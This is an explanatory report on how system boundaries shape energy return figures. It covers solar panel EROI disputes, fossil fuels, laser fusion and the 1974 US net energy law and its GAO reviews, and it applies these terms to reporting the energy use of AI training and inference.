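# System boundaries in energy return accounting and in reporting rules for AI energy use

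## What do energy return, energy payback time and system boundary mean?

Energy return accounting compares the energy that a device or fuel delivers with the energy used to obtain it. A solar panel generates electricity for decades, but factories first use energy to purify its silicon and make its glass and aluminium frame. Whether the panel delivers more energy than it took to make depends on how many of those uses an analyst counts and how long the panel works.

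Estimates of the energy use of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on similar choices. A figure for one chatbot answer may count only the energy used by the chip that computed it, or it may also include cooling the building, manufacturing the chip and the months of computation that produced the model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States are deciding which of these figures companies must report. The effect of these choices could be a reason against compulsory reporting, because the numbers might mislead, or equally a reason for it, because a common rule would make companies count the same things. Energy analysts faced this problem long before AI companies did, and their terms also apply to AI, with one large exception.

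### Net energy gain, EROI and payback time

Let E_in stand for all the energy that goes into making, running and retiring a device, and E_out for the energy it delivers over its life. Net energy gain is the difference between them, and energy return on investment (EROI) is the ratio:

Net energy gain = E_out − E_in

EROI = E_out / E_in

A device with an EROI above 1 has a positive net energy gain. If its EROI is below 1, it is an energy sink, which uses more energy than it supplies. A hundred identical panels have a hundred times the net gain of one panel but the same EROI, because net gain is a difference and EROI is a ratio.

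A one-unit change in EROI matters more when EROI is low. At an EROI of 20, obtaining the energy uses a twentieth of the amount delivered; at 10 it uses a tenth, and at 2 it uses half. *Order from Chaos* (Murphy, Hall and colleagues, 2011), which proposes a common method of calculation, puts oil at about 10 to 20 and corn ethanol below 2. An error of one unit therefore hardly matters for oil, but it can change whether corn ethanol counts as a net source of energy.

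Energy payback time is how long a device must run to deliver as much energy as people spent on it:

Energy payback time = E_in / annual output

When annual output is constant, E_out is simply annual output multiplied by lifetime. Putting that into the formula for EROI gives

EROI = (annual output × lifetime) / E_in = lifetime / energy payback time

The same relation appears in *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021), from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme set up within the International Energy Agency. The relation holds only when the energy invested and the energy returned are measured in the same unit.

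Take an invented device that costs 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and delivers 100 kWh a year.

| Lifetime | Energy delivered | Payback time | EROI | Net energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 200 kWh | 3 years (never reached) | 0.67 | −100 kWh |
| 10 years | 1,000 kWh | 3 years | 3.3 | 700 kWh |
| 30 years | 3,000 kWh | 3 years | 10 | 2,700 kWh |

The payback time is 3 years in every row, even for the device that breaks before then. EROI and net energy gain, however, depend directly on lifetime. Anyone who states an EROI has therefore assumed a lifetime, which for a recent technology is a forecast.

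In practice, lifetime affects payback time a little, because panels weaken with age. IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020) recommend assuming a 30-year life and a loss of 0.7 percentage points of output a year, which lowers average output over 30 years by 10.5%. At that rate of decline, the invented device has a payback time of 3.1 years if it lasts 10 years and 3.4 years if it lasts 30. Replacement parts also affect payback time. The small inverters that turn a home system's direct current into alternating current last about 15 years, so a 30-year account has to include a second one.

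The shortcut from payback time to EROI is less accurate when a device needs upkeep. The 2020 guidelines subtract the energy used for upkeep each year from that year's output before calculating payback time. If the invented device needed 10 kWh of upkeep a year, its payback time would be 300 / 90, or 3.3 years, and dividing its 30-year life by that figure would give an EROI of 9. The true value is 5, because 30 years of upkeep add another 300 kWh to E_in. For solar panels the gap is small, since nearly all the energy they require is used at the start.

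### System boundary

The system boundary defines which energy uses an account includes. Murphy and colleagues divide the choice of boundary into what to count as output and what to count as input.

An analyst can measure energy output as oil at the well, petrol at the pump or electricity at the power plant. IEA PVPS cites a study of the world's fossil fuels in which the average EROI at the point of extraction fell from about 50 to 30 over twenty years. It stayed near 8 for refined fuels at the point of use, and near 3 for electricity from those fuels. An analyst could therefore accurately cite the study as evidence of either decline or stability, depending on where output is measured.

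The chain of energy inputs has no natural end. A drilling rig burns diesel, which every analyst counts. Steelmakers also used energy to produce the rig's steel, other factories used energy to build the steelmakers' machines, and the steelworkers spend their wages on goods that took energy to make. Murphy and colleagues sort such inputs into five levels: direct energy and materials, indirect energy and materials, labour, supporting services, and environmental costs. They propose that every study report a "standard EROI", which counts only the first two levels, alongside any other figure its authors prefer.

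The solar guidelines set much the same boundary. IEA PVPS includes materials, manufacture, transport, installation, cleaning, repair and disposal, and leaves out staff commuting, administration, marketing, and research and development. This boundary is practical because analysts know inputs such as insurance only as sums of money, and IEA PVPS does not yet trust the methods for converting money into energy. But the omitted inputs also take energy. *Synthesis to Special Issue on New Studies in EROI*, an overview of a 2011 collection of papers, concludes that EROI estimates are probably all too high because they leave out labour and finance. It also finds that studies disagree mainly because they hold different views of what to count, and much less because they measure energy use differently. Better measurement alone would not settle such a dispute. In one over solar panels in Switzerland,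 one side calculated an EROI above 1 and the other an EROI below 1.

By widely accepted convention, analysts leave the energy in the fuel itself out of E_in, which makes EROI different from efficiency. In an example from the 2021 guidelines, a kilogram of coal holds 25.2 megajoules (MJ) of energy and yields 8.6 MJ of electricity. Mining and delivering the coal takes 2.3 MJ, and its share of building, running and dismantling the power plant accounts for another 0.11 MJ. The resulting EROI is about 3.5. If E_in included the 25.2 MJ in the coal, the ratio would be about 0.3 and every coal plant would be an energy sink. Analysts exclude it because E_in is meant to cover usable energy that society diverts from other purposes, and coal in the ground, like sunlight on a roof, is not yet usable.

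The coal example also shows the difference between embodied and operational energy. Embodied energy is the energy used to extract a device's materials and to manufacture and transport it. Operational energy is what the device uses while it runs. Almost all the energy invested in a solar panel is embodied, whereas about 95% of the energy invested in the coal plant goes into supplying fuel throughout its life.

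A system boundary also covers a period of time. Analysts sometimes divide an industry's energy output in one year by the energy it uses in the same year. Murphy and colleagues warn that this lowers the EROI in periods of heavy investment, since the returns arrive later. A fast-growing solar industry can have a low EROI by this measure even if each panel eventually returns many times the energy invested in it.

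### Functional units, allocation and units of energy

Life-cycle assessment, a standardised method for adding up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal, requires the analyst to name a functional unit, the unit of output to which the analyst assigns energy use. For solar power, IEA PVPS recommends one kWh of alternating-current electricity delivered to the grid. It rules out the square metre for comparing panel technologies, because one panel may deliver more electricity per square metre than another.

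Allocation is the rule for dividing a shared energy input. Some solar panels also serve as the roof or wall of a building. For these, the guidelines assign the semiconductor, cabling and electronics to the electricity, and the glass layer and supporting structure to the building. Assigning the glass to the electricity instead would lower the EROI of the same panel.

The last choice is which units to use. Primary energy is energy as it occurs in nature, such as the heat content of coal, and power plants lose much of it when they make electricity. On a grid that turns 30% of its primary energy into electricity, one kWh from the socket takes about 3.3 kWh of primary energy to produce. Analysts therefore need a conversion factor before they can add a kWh of electricity to a kWh of coal.

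The factor used to convert electricity into primary energy makes a large difference to EROI. IEA PVPS gives the example of a square metre of solar panel that requires 3,130 MJ of primary energy and delivers 26,400 MJ of electricity over 30 years. The ratio of the two is an EROI of about 8.5. Converting the electricity into the primary energy that the grid would have needed to produce it gives an EROI of 28 and a payback time of about 1.1 years. Both figures are valid, but each has a drawback. The first divides electricity by primary energy, so an EROI of 1 no longer marks the exact break-even point. The second depends on the efficiency of the local grid. If the grid converted 60% of its primary energy into electricity instead of 30%, the same panel's EROI would be about 14.

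### How AI models use energy

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers produce the weights by training the model, which means running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance with specialised examples or by rewarding good answers, and usually takes less computation.

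Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training did, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before the final answer, need more computation for each answer.

Training and inference run mostly on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The common types are graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers count the calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report, the largest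 training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute is measured in operations (FLOP), so converting it to energy requires knowing how many operations the chips perform per joule. At a round figure of 10¹² operations per joule, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million kWh, and chips twice as efficient would need half that. A law that requires companies to disclose compute therefore gives the public different information from one that requires them to disclose energy.

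The accelerators sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections. According to the IEA, traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 megawatts, and the very large ones built for AI can draw more than 100. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres, including those that do no AI work, at 485 billion kWh in 2025 and projects about 950 billion in 2030.

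Operators measure a data centre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, for each kWh the computers use, the data centre uses another 0.2 kWh for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. PUE excludes the energy used to manufacture the equipment. It also doesn't measure whether the computers do useful work, so the energy used by an idle server still counts as computing energy.

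The terms from energy analysis can be applied to AI with some care. Accelerators have embodied energy, as solar panels do. The electricity used for training is an up-front energy input for the model but operational energy for the chips. When that electricity is allocated across the model's later answers, the amount per answer depends on how many answers the model gives before its developer retires it, much as a solar panel's EROI depends on its lifetime.

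Choosing a functional unit is harder for AI than for electricity. One kWh on the grid is much like another, but the IEA reports that generating video or carrying out a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. An average per query would therefore depend as much on what people asked for as on the system's efficiency. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) proposes a narrower unit, one token (a word or piece of a word) produced to a set standard of speed and quality. The standard prevents a small model that uses little energy but writes bad text from looking better than a large one that writes good text.

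### Why AI accounts have no break-even point

Energy devices such as solar panels both use and produce energy. An AI model uses electricity but produces text, images or computer code, which nobody measures in kWh. Its EROI is therefore formally zero, as it is for a refrigerator or a hospital, but this does not show whether the model is worth the energy it uses. Some analysts would count the energy that AI saves elsewhere as a return, but those savings occur in other people's factories and buildings and are much harder to establish than the output of a solar panel.

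AI use returns no energy, so it has no payback time and no EROI of 1 to separate sources from sinks. Its energy use is reported as a total, such as the energy of a training run, or as an amount per functional unit. A wider boundary can push a solar panel's EROI below 1. AI figures have no such threshold, but a wider boundary can still make them larger and change how companies compare. Suppose one company reports 0.2 watt-hours per answer and counts only its accelerators, while a competitor reports 0.3 and counts the whole data centre. The first company's figure is lower, but it may well use more energy per answer when its whole data centre is counted.

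## Why can one study call a device an energy source and another an energy sink?

Two papers in *Energy Policy*, both titled *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems*, reach opposite conclusions about solar panels in Switzerland. Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016) calculated an EROI of 0.8, which would make the panels an energy sink. In reply, Raugei, Sgouridis and 20 colleagues (2017) calculated 9 to 10 with the conventional boundary for solar studies and 7 to 8 with a wider one.

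The system boundary explains only part of the gap. Ferroni and Hopkirk counted storage, wages and interest, which most solar studies leave out, but the two teams also used very different figures for the panels themselves. A rule that fixed the boundary would not have removed the disagreement over the panels.

### The two Swiss accounts

Both papers give their figures in kWh of electricity per square metre of panel. Where a factory burns fuel, they count the electricity that a power plant could have made from it at 38% efficiency. Both assume that a panel lasts 25 years, so lifetime explains none of the gap, although Ferroni and Hopkirk thought German recycling records pointed to a life nearer 17 years.

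| kWh of electricity per square metre | Ferroni and Hopkirk | Raugei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output over 25 years | 2,203 | 2,827 |
| Manufacture | 1,300 | 290 |
| Faulty equipment | 90 | 3–20 |
| Storage and grid integration | 349 | none |
| Labour and capital | 925 | 54–100 |
| Total input | 2,664 | 347–410 |
| EROI, counting manufacture and faulty equipment | 1.6 | 9.1–9.7 |
| EROI, counting every item listed | 0.8 | 6.9–8.1 |

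The ratio of 1.6 corrects the 1.7 printed by Raugei and colleagues, which is 2,203 divided by 1,300. Their own formula for the conventional boundary also adds the 90 kWh for faulty equipment to the 1,300, which gives 1.6.

The payback times differ just as much. Ferroni and Hopkirk's panel delivers about 88 kWh per square metre in an average year, so it would need about 30 years to return the 2,664 kWh used for it, five years longer than they expect it to last. Raugei and colleagues' panel returns the energy for its manufacture and faulty parts in 2.6 to 2.7 years. With the same narrow list of energy inputs, Ferroni and Hopkirk's panel would take almost 16 years.

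### Differences in the data

At the conventional boundary, both teams count the same two inputs, but one ratio is about six times the other entirely because their data differ. Raugei and colleagues' panel delivers about 1.3 times as much electricity as the other team's and takes less than a quarter as much energy to make.

Ferroni and Hopkirk took their manufacturing figure from seven earlier studies, most of them 6 to 18 years old. One assumed silicon wafers 350 micrometres thick, with another 300 micrometres lost as sawdust per wafer. That comes to about 16 grams of silicon per watt of panel capacity, whereas manufacturers have used less than 6 grams since 2013. According to Raugei and colleagues, using less silicon alone saves 416 kWh per square metre. Their own manufacturing figure of 290 comes from a 2016 study of the panels then on the market, weighted for a country where nearly all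 panels are on roofs. Two other recent studies, both of ground-mounted panels, gave 323 and 338. Even with the higher figure, the EROI would be about 8.

Ferroni and Hopkirk cite a review of 28 studies in which manufacturing energy ranged from 300 to 2,000 kWh per square metre, with a median of 585. They preferred the studies from Asia, which gave higher and more consistent values, because Chinese companies had taken over most of the world's production. If they had used the median and kept every other number the same, their EROI would have been about 1.1. They put the possible error in their result at 15%, so an EROI of 1.1 would be too close to break-even to show whether the device was an energy source or a sink.

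Both teams started from similar Swiss output statistics. Ferroni and Hopkirk averaged ten years of production, which gave 106 kWh per square metre a year, then subtracted 1% a year for ageing and 5% for time out of service. Raugei and colleagues object that the national statistics already reflect time out of service, because a panel produces nothing then. They also object to the ten-year average, because panels improved during those years. They instead fitted a trend line to the same decade, which gave 120 kWh for current panels, and assumed ageing of 0.5% a year.

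Old data affect many other solar studies. Rembrandt Koppelaar tried to reproduce the results of 29 of them and succeeded with about half, according to Resilience's *EROEI estimates show PV to be a fully mature technology* (2016). He then recalculated them with one common boundary and found average EROIs of 8.6 and 9.2 for the two main types of silicon panel. The data were on average seven years older than the studies that used them. Among studies with manufacturing data from after 2008, payback times were about half as long and EROIs about twice as high. Koppelaar assumed much stronger sunlight than Switzerland receives, so his averages don't directly test either Swiss result. But his work does show that studies with a common boundary can still differ widely when their manufacturing data come from different years.

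### How boundary and data combine

Adding each team's extra energy inputs to the other team's panel separates the two causes. The columns in the table below show whose figures are used for output, manufacture and faulty equipment, and the rows show which extra inputs are added.

| Costs added | Ferroni and Hopkirk's panel | Raugei and colleagues' panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 9.1–9.7 |
| Raugei and colleagues' labour and capital | 1.5 | 6.9–8.1 |
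| Ferroni and Hopkirk's storage, labour and capital | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The energy return falls below 1 only when Ferroni and Hopkirk's manufacturing data are combined with their full list of energy inputs. Applying the full list to Raugei and colleagues' panel does not make it an energy sink, and neither does using Ferroni and Hopkirk's manufacturing data without the extra inputs.

The table also shows that the effect of a boundary depends on the data. Ferroni and Hopkirk's extra energy inputs come to 1,274 kWh per square metre. This is slightly less than the energy for their own panel, so adding it roughly halves their EROI. It is about four times the energy for Raugei and colleagues' panel, so adding it there divides the EROI by about five. As factories become more efficient, any fixed energy input outside the factory becomes a larger share of the total, and the choice of boundary matters more.

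Any single percentage for the boundary's share of the dispute would therefore be wrong. The 2011 overview attributed most disagreements between EROI studies to different views of what to count, and that explains one part of the Swiss case. The other part is a disagreement about facts, which better or newer measurements could settle.

### Whether to count storage

Ferroni and Hopkirk argue that an account of solar power should include the energy needed to match supply to demand, because solar panels produce electricity when the sun shines, which is not always when customers need it. They consider the IEA's guidelines suitable for comparing one type of panel with another but not for comparing solar power with other sources.

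The study assumes that a quarter of the panel's output goes through pumped storage, in which pumps lift water to a high reservoir and turbines recover the energy later. Storage loses 27% of that energy, or 149 kWh per square metre over the panel's life. Building the storage adds 100 kWh, building backup gas plants 25, adapting the grid 25 and operating it 50, for a total of 349 kWh per square metre.

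Raugei and colleagues reply that counting storage changes the question. Someone deciding whether to install another solar panel wants to know how much energy it will add to the existing grid. No grid-connected solar plant in Switzerland required batteries in 2016, so that calculation included no storage. Whether solar panels alone could meet all of a country's demand is a different question, and few energy sources could do so. A nuclear plant runs at a steady rate, so it would also need storage or spare capacity to follow daily peaks. Ferroni and Hopkirk compare solar with nuclear power but add storage only to solar.

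Raugei and colleagues also dispute the amount of storage needed. Ferroni and Hopkirk give no source for their assumption that a quarter of the output needs storing. Raugei and colleagues cite research on Germany in which a system with 87% renewable energy stores about 8% of its electricity. Switzerland already gets almost a third of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, which can hold back water while the sun shines. Raugei and some of his 21 co-authors also helped write the IEA guidelines that Ferroni and Hopkirk criticise. That gives them a stake in the conventional boundary, but it does not weaken the point about nuclear power, since any comparison needs the same boundary on both sides.

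Solar power has grown much since then, and storage is harder to leave out. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) reports that Germany had to discard about 1.4 billion kWh of solar electricity in 2024, or 3 to 4% of its solar output. A loss of that size lowers EROI by the same 3 to 4%, which is still small.

Beck then estimates how much energy a reliable supply would take, using a simplified model of a Central European system with 80% wind and 20% solar power. Without storage or backup, the EROI is 10.7 to 16.0, even after counting replacement inverters, upkeep and stronger grids. One hour of battery storage reduces it to between 7.1 and 12.5, and 24 hours reduces it to between 0.7 and 2.3. Storing energy between seasons as hydrogen gives 3.4 to 7.7.

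In Beck's model the panels are the same in every case, so changing the boundary alone can turn a system from an energy source into a possible energy sink. The range for 24-hour batteries includes values above and below 1, partly because estimates of the energy needed to make a battery differ by more than a factor of two. Beck presents these cases as benchmarks, not as recommended designs. He also divides electricity by primary energy, so 1 is only an approximate break-even point. The model does not support Ferroni and Hopkirk's manufacturing data, but it does support their view that storage can dominate the energy account of a system that relies heavily on sun and wind.

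### Whether to count labour and capital

Ferroni and Hopkirk's largest extra item is 925 kWh per square metre for labour and capital. Labour accounts for 505 kWh of this. To calculate that figure, they add up the costs of project management, installation, 25 years of operation and dismantling, which come to 1,175 Swiss francs per square metre. They then multiply the total by 0.43 kWh per franc, the Swiss economy's average energy use per franc of output, including energy embodied in imports. The other 420 kWh, for capital, represent interest and taxes converted in the same way.

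Raugei and colleagues see two errors in this method. First, the price of a panel already includes the cost of the factory's electricity, so an analyst who counts that electricity and then converts the price into energy has counted it twice. Second, the method treats what installers buy with their wages, such as heating and food, as energy that the installation consumed. Koppelaar, whom Raugei and colleagues quote, sees this spending as a way of sharing out society's surplus energy.

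The double-counting objection is only partly right. Ferroni and Hopkirk subtract the repayment of the original investment and keep the interest and taxes, which do not pay for panels. Raugei and colleagues call the double counting "at least partial". Their objection to counting wages is more fundamental, because no measurement can settle it. Workers' consumption should not count as energy used for solar power if they would use the same energy in any job, but there is a case for counting it if an economy could not provide installers without feeding and housing them.

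Much of the numerical gap comes from the amount of money each study counts. Raugei and colleagues also calculate a figure for services such as installation, project management and insurance, and they use almost the same energy per franc as Ferroni and Hopkirk. Their 54 to 100 kWh correspond to about 130 to 240 francs per square metre, while Ferroni and Hopkirk's 925 kWh correspond to about 2,150. Part of that difference comes from the boundary, since the larger sum includes interest, taxes and decades of operation. Another part comes from prices. Ferroni and Hopkirk assume, from personal experience, that a solar system costs 6,000 francs per kilowatt of capacity, while Raugei and colleagues cite a Swiss average of 2,800 for homes.

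### Hall's case for wide boundaries

Charles Hall, a systems ecologist who helped develop EROI, defends wide boundaries without accepting all of Ferroni and Hopkirk's method. In *The Real EROI of Photovoltaic Systems*, Hall (2016) advises analysts to "follow the money", because whoever receives a payment can spend it on goods and services that take energy to produce. A solar plant cannot operate without many of the things its owner pays for, even if they play no part in making the panels.

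Hall and Pedro Prieto, an engineer who had built solar plants in Spain, applied this approach to the Spanish solar industry. They used physical measurements where they could and otherwise converted payments into energy. Panels and inverters accounted for only about a third of the energy invested. With a lifetime of 25 years, the EROI for 2008 was 2.45, much lower than most published figures but still above 1. Ferroni and Hopkirk cite this work to support their own, noting that Spanish plants run for 1.9 times as many productive hours a year as Swiss ones. But dividing 2.45 by 1.9 gives about 1.3, so with Hall and Prieto's energy inputs, a Swiss panel would still be a weak energy source, not a sink.

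Hall does not recommend counting the energy behind workers' full salaries as a general practice. Where analysts disagree about an item such as labour, he wants them to publish the result with and without it. He puts the uncertainty in his own studies within 25% if he leaves out full salaries and does not give electricity three times the weight of fuel. Counting full salaries and weighting electricity that way makes results vary by a factor of two or three. He also repeats the call for every study to include the standard EROI.

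The chemist Ugo Bardi, who published Hall's note and later joined Raugei's reply, answered that the two boundaries serve different purposes. A life-cycle assessment of the plant, which he says gives an EROI of 11 or 12, shows whether a panel is an energy source or a sink. The wider account addresses whether solar power could support an industrial civilisation, which depends on what that civilisation includes. Bardi accepts Hall and Prieto's low figure as an answer to the second question but rejects Ferroni and Hopkirk's paper.

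This distinction resolves the disagreement between Hall and Bardi better than it resolves the Swiss one. Hall's and Bardi's figures can both be correct because they include different energy inputs. Ferroni and Hopkirk's 1,300 kWh and Raugei and colleagues' 290 kWh are both estimates of the energy needed to make a square metre of the same kind of solar system, so they cannot both be correct for panels on sale in 2016.

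### The reply of 2017 and current payback times

In a reply, Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk (2017) defended the original paper's conclusion that solar panels in Switzerland and countries to its north are an energy sink. They also argued that the case made by Raugei and colleagues has weak points.

Later manufacturing data favour Raugei and colleagues. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put the energy payback time of current solar systems at about one year, depending on location, and attribute the improvement to using less silicon per watt of capacity. Commercial silicon panels also convert almost 25% of sunlight into electricity, up from about 17% ten years earlier. With an energy payback time of one year, a panel that lasts 20 years has an EROI of about 20.

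That figure excludes storage and wages, so it doesn't resolve every objection from Ferroni and Hopkirk, but it does make their manufacturing figure of 1,300 kWh untenable for panels sold today. At 88 kWh a year, recovering that much energy would take almost 15 years, even without counting interest or batteries.

### Fossil fuels at the well and at the point of use

The teams in the Swiss dispute disagreed about inputs, but for fossil fuels, the point at which an analyst measures output matters at least as much. In a 2019 study of the world's fossil fuels, Paul Brockway and colleagues found an EROI of about 30 at the well or mine and about 6 at the point of use. The point-of-use figure covers 1995 to 2011 and, according to *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (2025), includes the energy for processing, transport and distribution as well as extraction.

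If an analyst compares the first figure with Raugei and colleagues' 9 to 10 for Swiss solar panels, fossil fuels appear to return about three times as much energy, but with the second figure the solar panels appear to return more. Even the second comparison is rough, because the solar figure excludes the grid that carries electricity from the installation to customers.

Analysts disagree about where to measure energy return. Hall (2025), in *Energy return on investment (EROI)*, holds that the ratio most properly measures energy at the point of capture from nature. In 2016, he also urged analysts to calculate solar power's EROI at the point of use, at least as a check. An oil company choosing between two fields can use the figure at the well, but a government comparing petrol with solar electricity needs to know how much energy reaches the user.

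The formula can matter as much as the point of measurement. Energy producers often consume some of their own output, as when a coal mine burns its own coal. Norway and Cavalié (2026), in *What Do EROIs Measure?*, give an example in which a producer takes 1 unit of energy from the rest of the economy, consumes 9 units of its own output and delivers 10. If the 9 units count as an investment, the EROI is 10 / (1 + 9), or 1, and the producer only breaks even. If they count as lost output, the EROI is 10 / 1, or 10, even though the physical flows are the same.

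For Chinese coal between 1995 and 2010, the first formula gives an EROI of about 25 to 35 and the second gives 85 to 220. Norway and Cavalié argue for the second because it measures what society gains from the energy it gives up. In their example, society gives up 1 unit and receives 10, regardless of what happens inside the mine. Other researchers object that the second formula makes a wasteful but self-sufficient producer look extremely good, and that the coal it burns could have gone to customers. The first formula is more useful to an engineer who wants to reduce waste, and the second to an economist who wants to know the surplus.

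Counting storage losses as an input or subtracting them from output makes little difference to the Swiss result. Ferroni and Hopkirk count the 149 kWh lost in pumped storage as an input and get an EROI of 0.83. Subtracting it from the panel's output instead would give 0.82.

### Laser fusion at the target and at the wall socket

Two correct energy ratios for the same nuclear fusion experiment can differ widely. The National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory, fires lasers at a small capsule of hydrogen fuel. In December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and the fusion reactions released 3.15 MJ, a return of about 1.5 when measured at the target. Physicists celebrated this as the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser light had supplied.

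The lasers drew about 300 MJ from the electricity grid, so the return measured at the wall socket was about 0.01. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, which raised the return to about 4.1 at the target but only to about 0.03 at the wall socket.

The ratio at the target is the relevant one for the laboratory's original question, whether a small amount of fuel could ignite. For a power station, the relevant boundary is the wall socket, but even the ratio measured there overstates the energy return. The fusion energy emerges as heat and radiation, and a power plant could turn only part of it into electricity. Neither ratio includes the energy used to build the lasers or make the capsule.

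## What happened when laws required energy to be counted over a life cycle?

The United States made net energy analysis a legal requirement in 1974, a year after the Arab oil embargo. The *Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974* created a research programme for energy sources other than nuclear power, and Congress thought the programme might cost $20 billion or more over ten years. Section 5(a)(5) required officials evaluating a proposal to analyse and consider how much net energy the technology could produce in commercial use.

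The provision is a single sentence that does not define net energy, list the inputs to count or set a minimum yield. The same section refers to a procedure elsewhere in the Act for water use, but Congress left the method for net energy to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The duty fell on the agency that distributed the funding, whereas bills on AI data centres would require companies to report.

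### The review of 1977

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, checked ERDA's progress after two and a half years. In *Net Energy Analysis*, Canfield (1977) found that ERDA had paid for several studies but made very little use of the results. In its national plan of April 1976, ERDA called net energy analysis important and cited two completed studies, but Canfield saw no sign that planners had relied on either. ERDA officials replied that the results would be unreliable until analysts had solved the method's problems.

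Both the officials and outside analysts called choosing boundaries the hardest of those problems. Some studies stopped counting where fuel enters mass distribution. Others added the fuel that miners leave in the ground and the losses in processing. A few tried to include workers' commutes and the energy needed to build new communities in remote areas.

Canfield illustrated the result with two studies that used different methods and boundaries. These are their ratios of energy yield to energy input:

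| Technology | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 25.6 | below 1 |
| Geothermal power | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| Solar electricity | 4.2 | below 1 |
| Nuclear fission | 4.1 | 2.7 |

ERDA was supposed to use such ratios to set priorities, but the two studies would have led it to opposite priorities. In Study A, the ratio for oil shale was more than three times the ratio for geothermal power. In Study B, geothermal power had a much higher ratio than oil shale, which consumed more energy than it produced.

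Different boundaries alone may not explain the differences between the two studies' ratios. Counting more inputs can only lower a ratio, so if Study B had used a wider boundary for every technology, all its ratios would be lower than Study A's, but its geothermal ratio is more than seven times as high. The studies must also have differed in method or data, or Study B's boundary must have been wider than Study A's for some technologies and narrower for others.

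Analysts at the time had three main methods. In process analysis, they listed the equipment, materials and fuel used at each step and estimated the energy in each. In input-output analysis, they traced payments between industries and converted those payments into energy values. In eco-energetics, they also assigned energy values to services from nature, such as the air and water purification lost when a strip mine replaces grassland. ERDA planned to use process analysis for direct inputs and input-output analysis for indirect ones, much as Hall and Prieto later did for Spanish solar plants.

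Analysts had little data whichever method they chose. They had trouble finding out how much energy went into a coal-mining machine or the concrete of a power plant, and the figures they found were often old or did not apply to the region or site they were studying.

Most of the ERDA divisions that Canfield examined did not use net energy. The solar division doubted the methods behind the existing net energy studies, so it ranked the seven technologies it was developing by criteria such as market readiness and social impact. Fusion officials thought a net energy study would be meaningless until someone could describe a working fusion plant. The conservation divisions scored projects by formal criteria that included energy savings but not net energy, and one of them had no plans to add it.

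### The fossil energy office's modules

ERDA's Office of Fossil Energy was the exception, because its planners routinely used net energy analysis. They built their analyses from modules that each covered one step between the mine and the customer. For synthetic gas made from coal, separate modules covered mining, with or without restoring the land; transport by truck, train, barge or pipeline; coal preparation; and conversion to gas.

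With this method, someone comparing two ways of turning coal into gas had to recalculate only one module. Suppose two gasifiers use the same amount of coal, which takes 2 units of energy to mine and deliver, and each produces 20 units of gas. If the first gasifier uses 3 units of energy and the second uses 5, their EROIs are 4 and 2.9. If an analyst with a wider boundary counted 4 units for mining and delivery instead of 2, the EROIs would fall to 2.9 and 2.2, but the first gasifier would still be better by the same 2 units of net energy.

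That advantage disappears when the technologies share few steps. Solar power needs no coal mine, so comparing it with coal gas depends on how much energy an analyst counts at the mine.

The office also did less than the Act required. It analysed generic processes, but its divisions did not usually calculate the net energy of individual proposals. They relied on equipment specifications and on materials and heat balances, which showed how efficient a process was. Planners could combine those figures with the existing modules into a full net energy analysis, but they did so only when someone outside the office required it. They saw little need because every process in the programme had shown a positive yield.

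The office analysed oil shale among other fuels, and in Study B oil shale was an energy sink. The office used the same modules each time, which made its comparisons consistent but could not show whether its boundary was wide enough.

### The review of 1982 and the law today

Canfield recommended that ERDA adopt a plan with target dates and report to Congress every year. Five years later, GAO's *DOE Funds New Energy Technologies Without Estimating Potential Net Energy Yields* (1982) concluded that the Department of Energy had not performed or used the analysis as the law required. The department questioned whether the method was feasible or useful. GAO rejected its arguments and said the obstacles had been overcome or could be. GAO warned that without the analysis, the department might fund a technology that looked economically attractive but had a poor net energy yield.

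GAO asked the department to require uniform data on energy and materials in proposals, to use comparable methods to estimate costs, and to build a database of indirect energy use. According to GAO's record, the department disagreed with all three recommendations and did not intend to act on them. GAO also wanted Congress to make the department show at budget hearings that it had considered net energy. Congress never did, because its interest in new energy technology had faded after large budget cuts.

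The provision is still in force. As of May 2026, the US Code contains the 1974 sentence unchanged under the heading *Research, development, and demonstration program governing principles*. David Murphy, lead author of the proposal for a standard EROI, wrote in a 2013 account, reprinted by Alice Friedemann on the blog *Energy Skeptic*, that the provision "was never adopted and was eventually dropped". That is close to the truth about what officials did, but Congress did not repeal the sentence.

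### Why the 1974 requirement failed

Disagreement over boundaries explains why ERDA could not rank solar power against oil shale in 1977, but it explains less well the lack of progress by 1982. The Office of Fossil Energy worked under the same vague sentence and chose a boundary. The rest of the agency could have done the same, and in 1977 a contractor was already helping to draft guidelines on boundaries and data.

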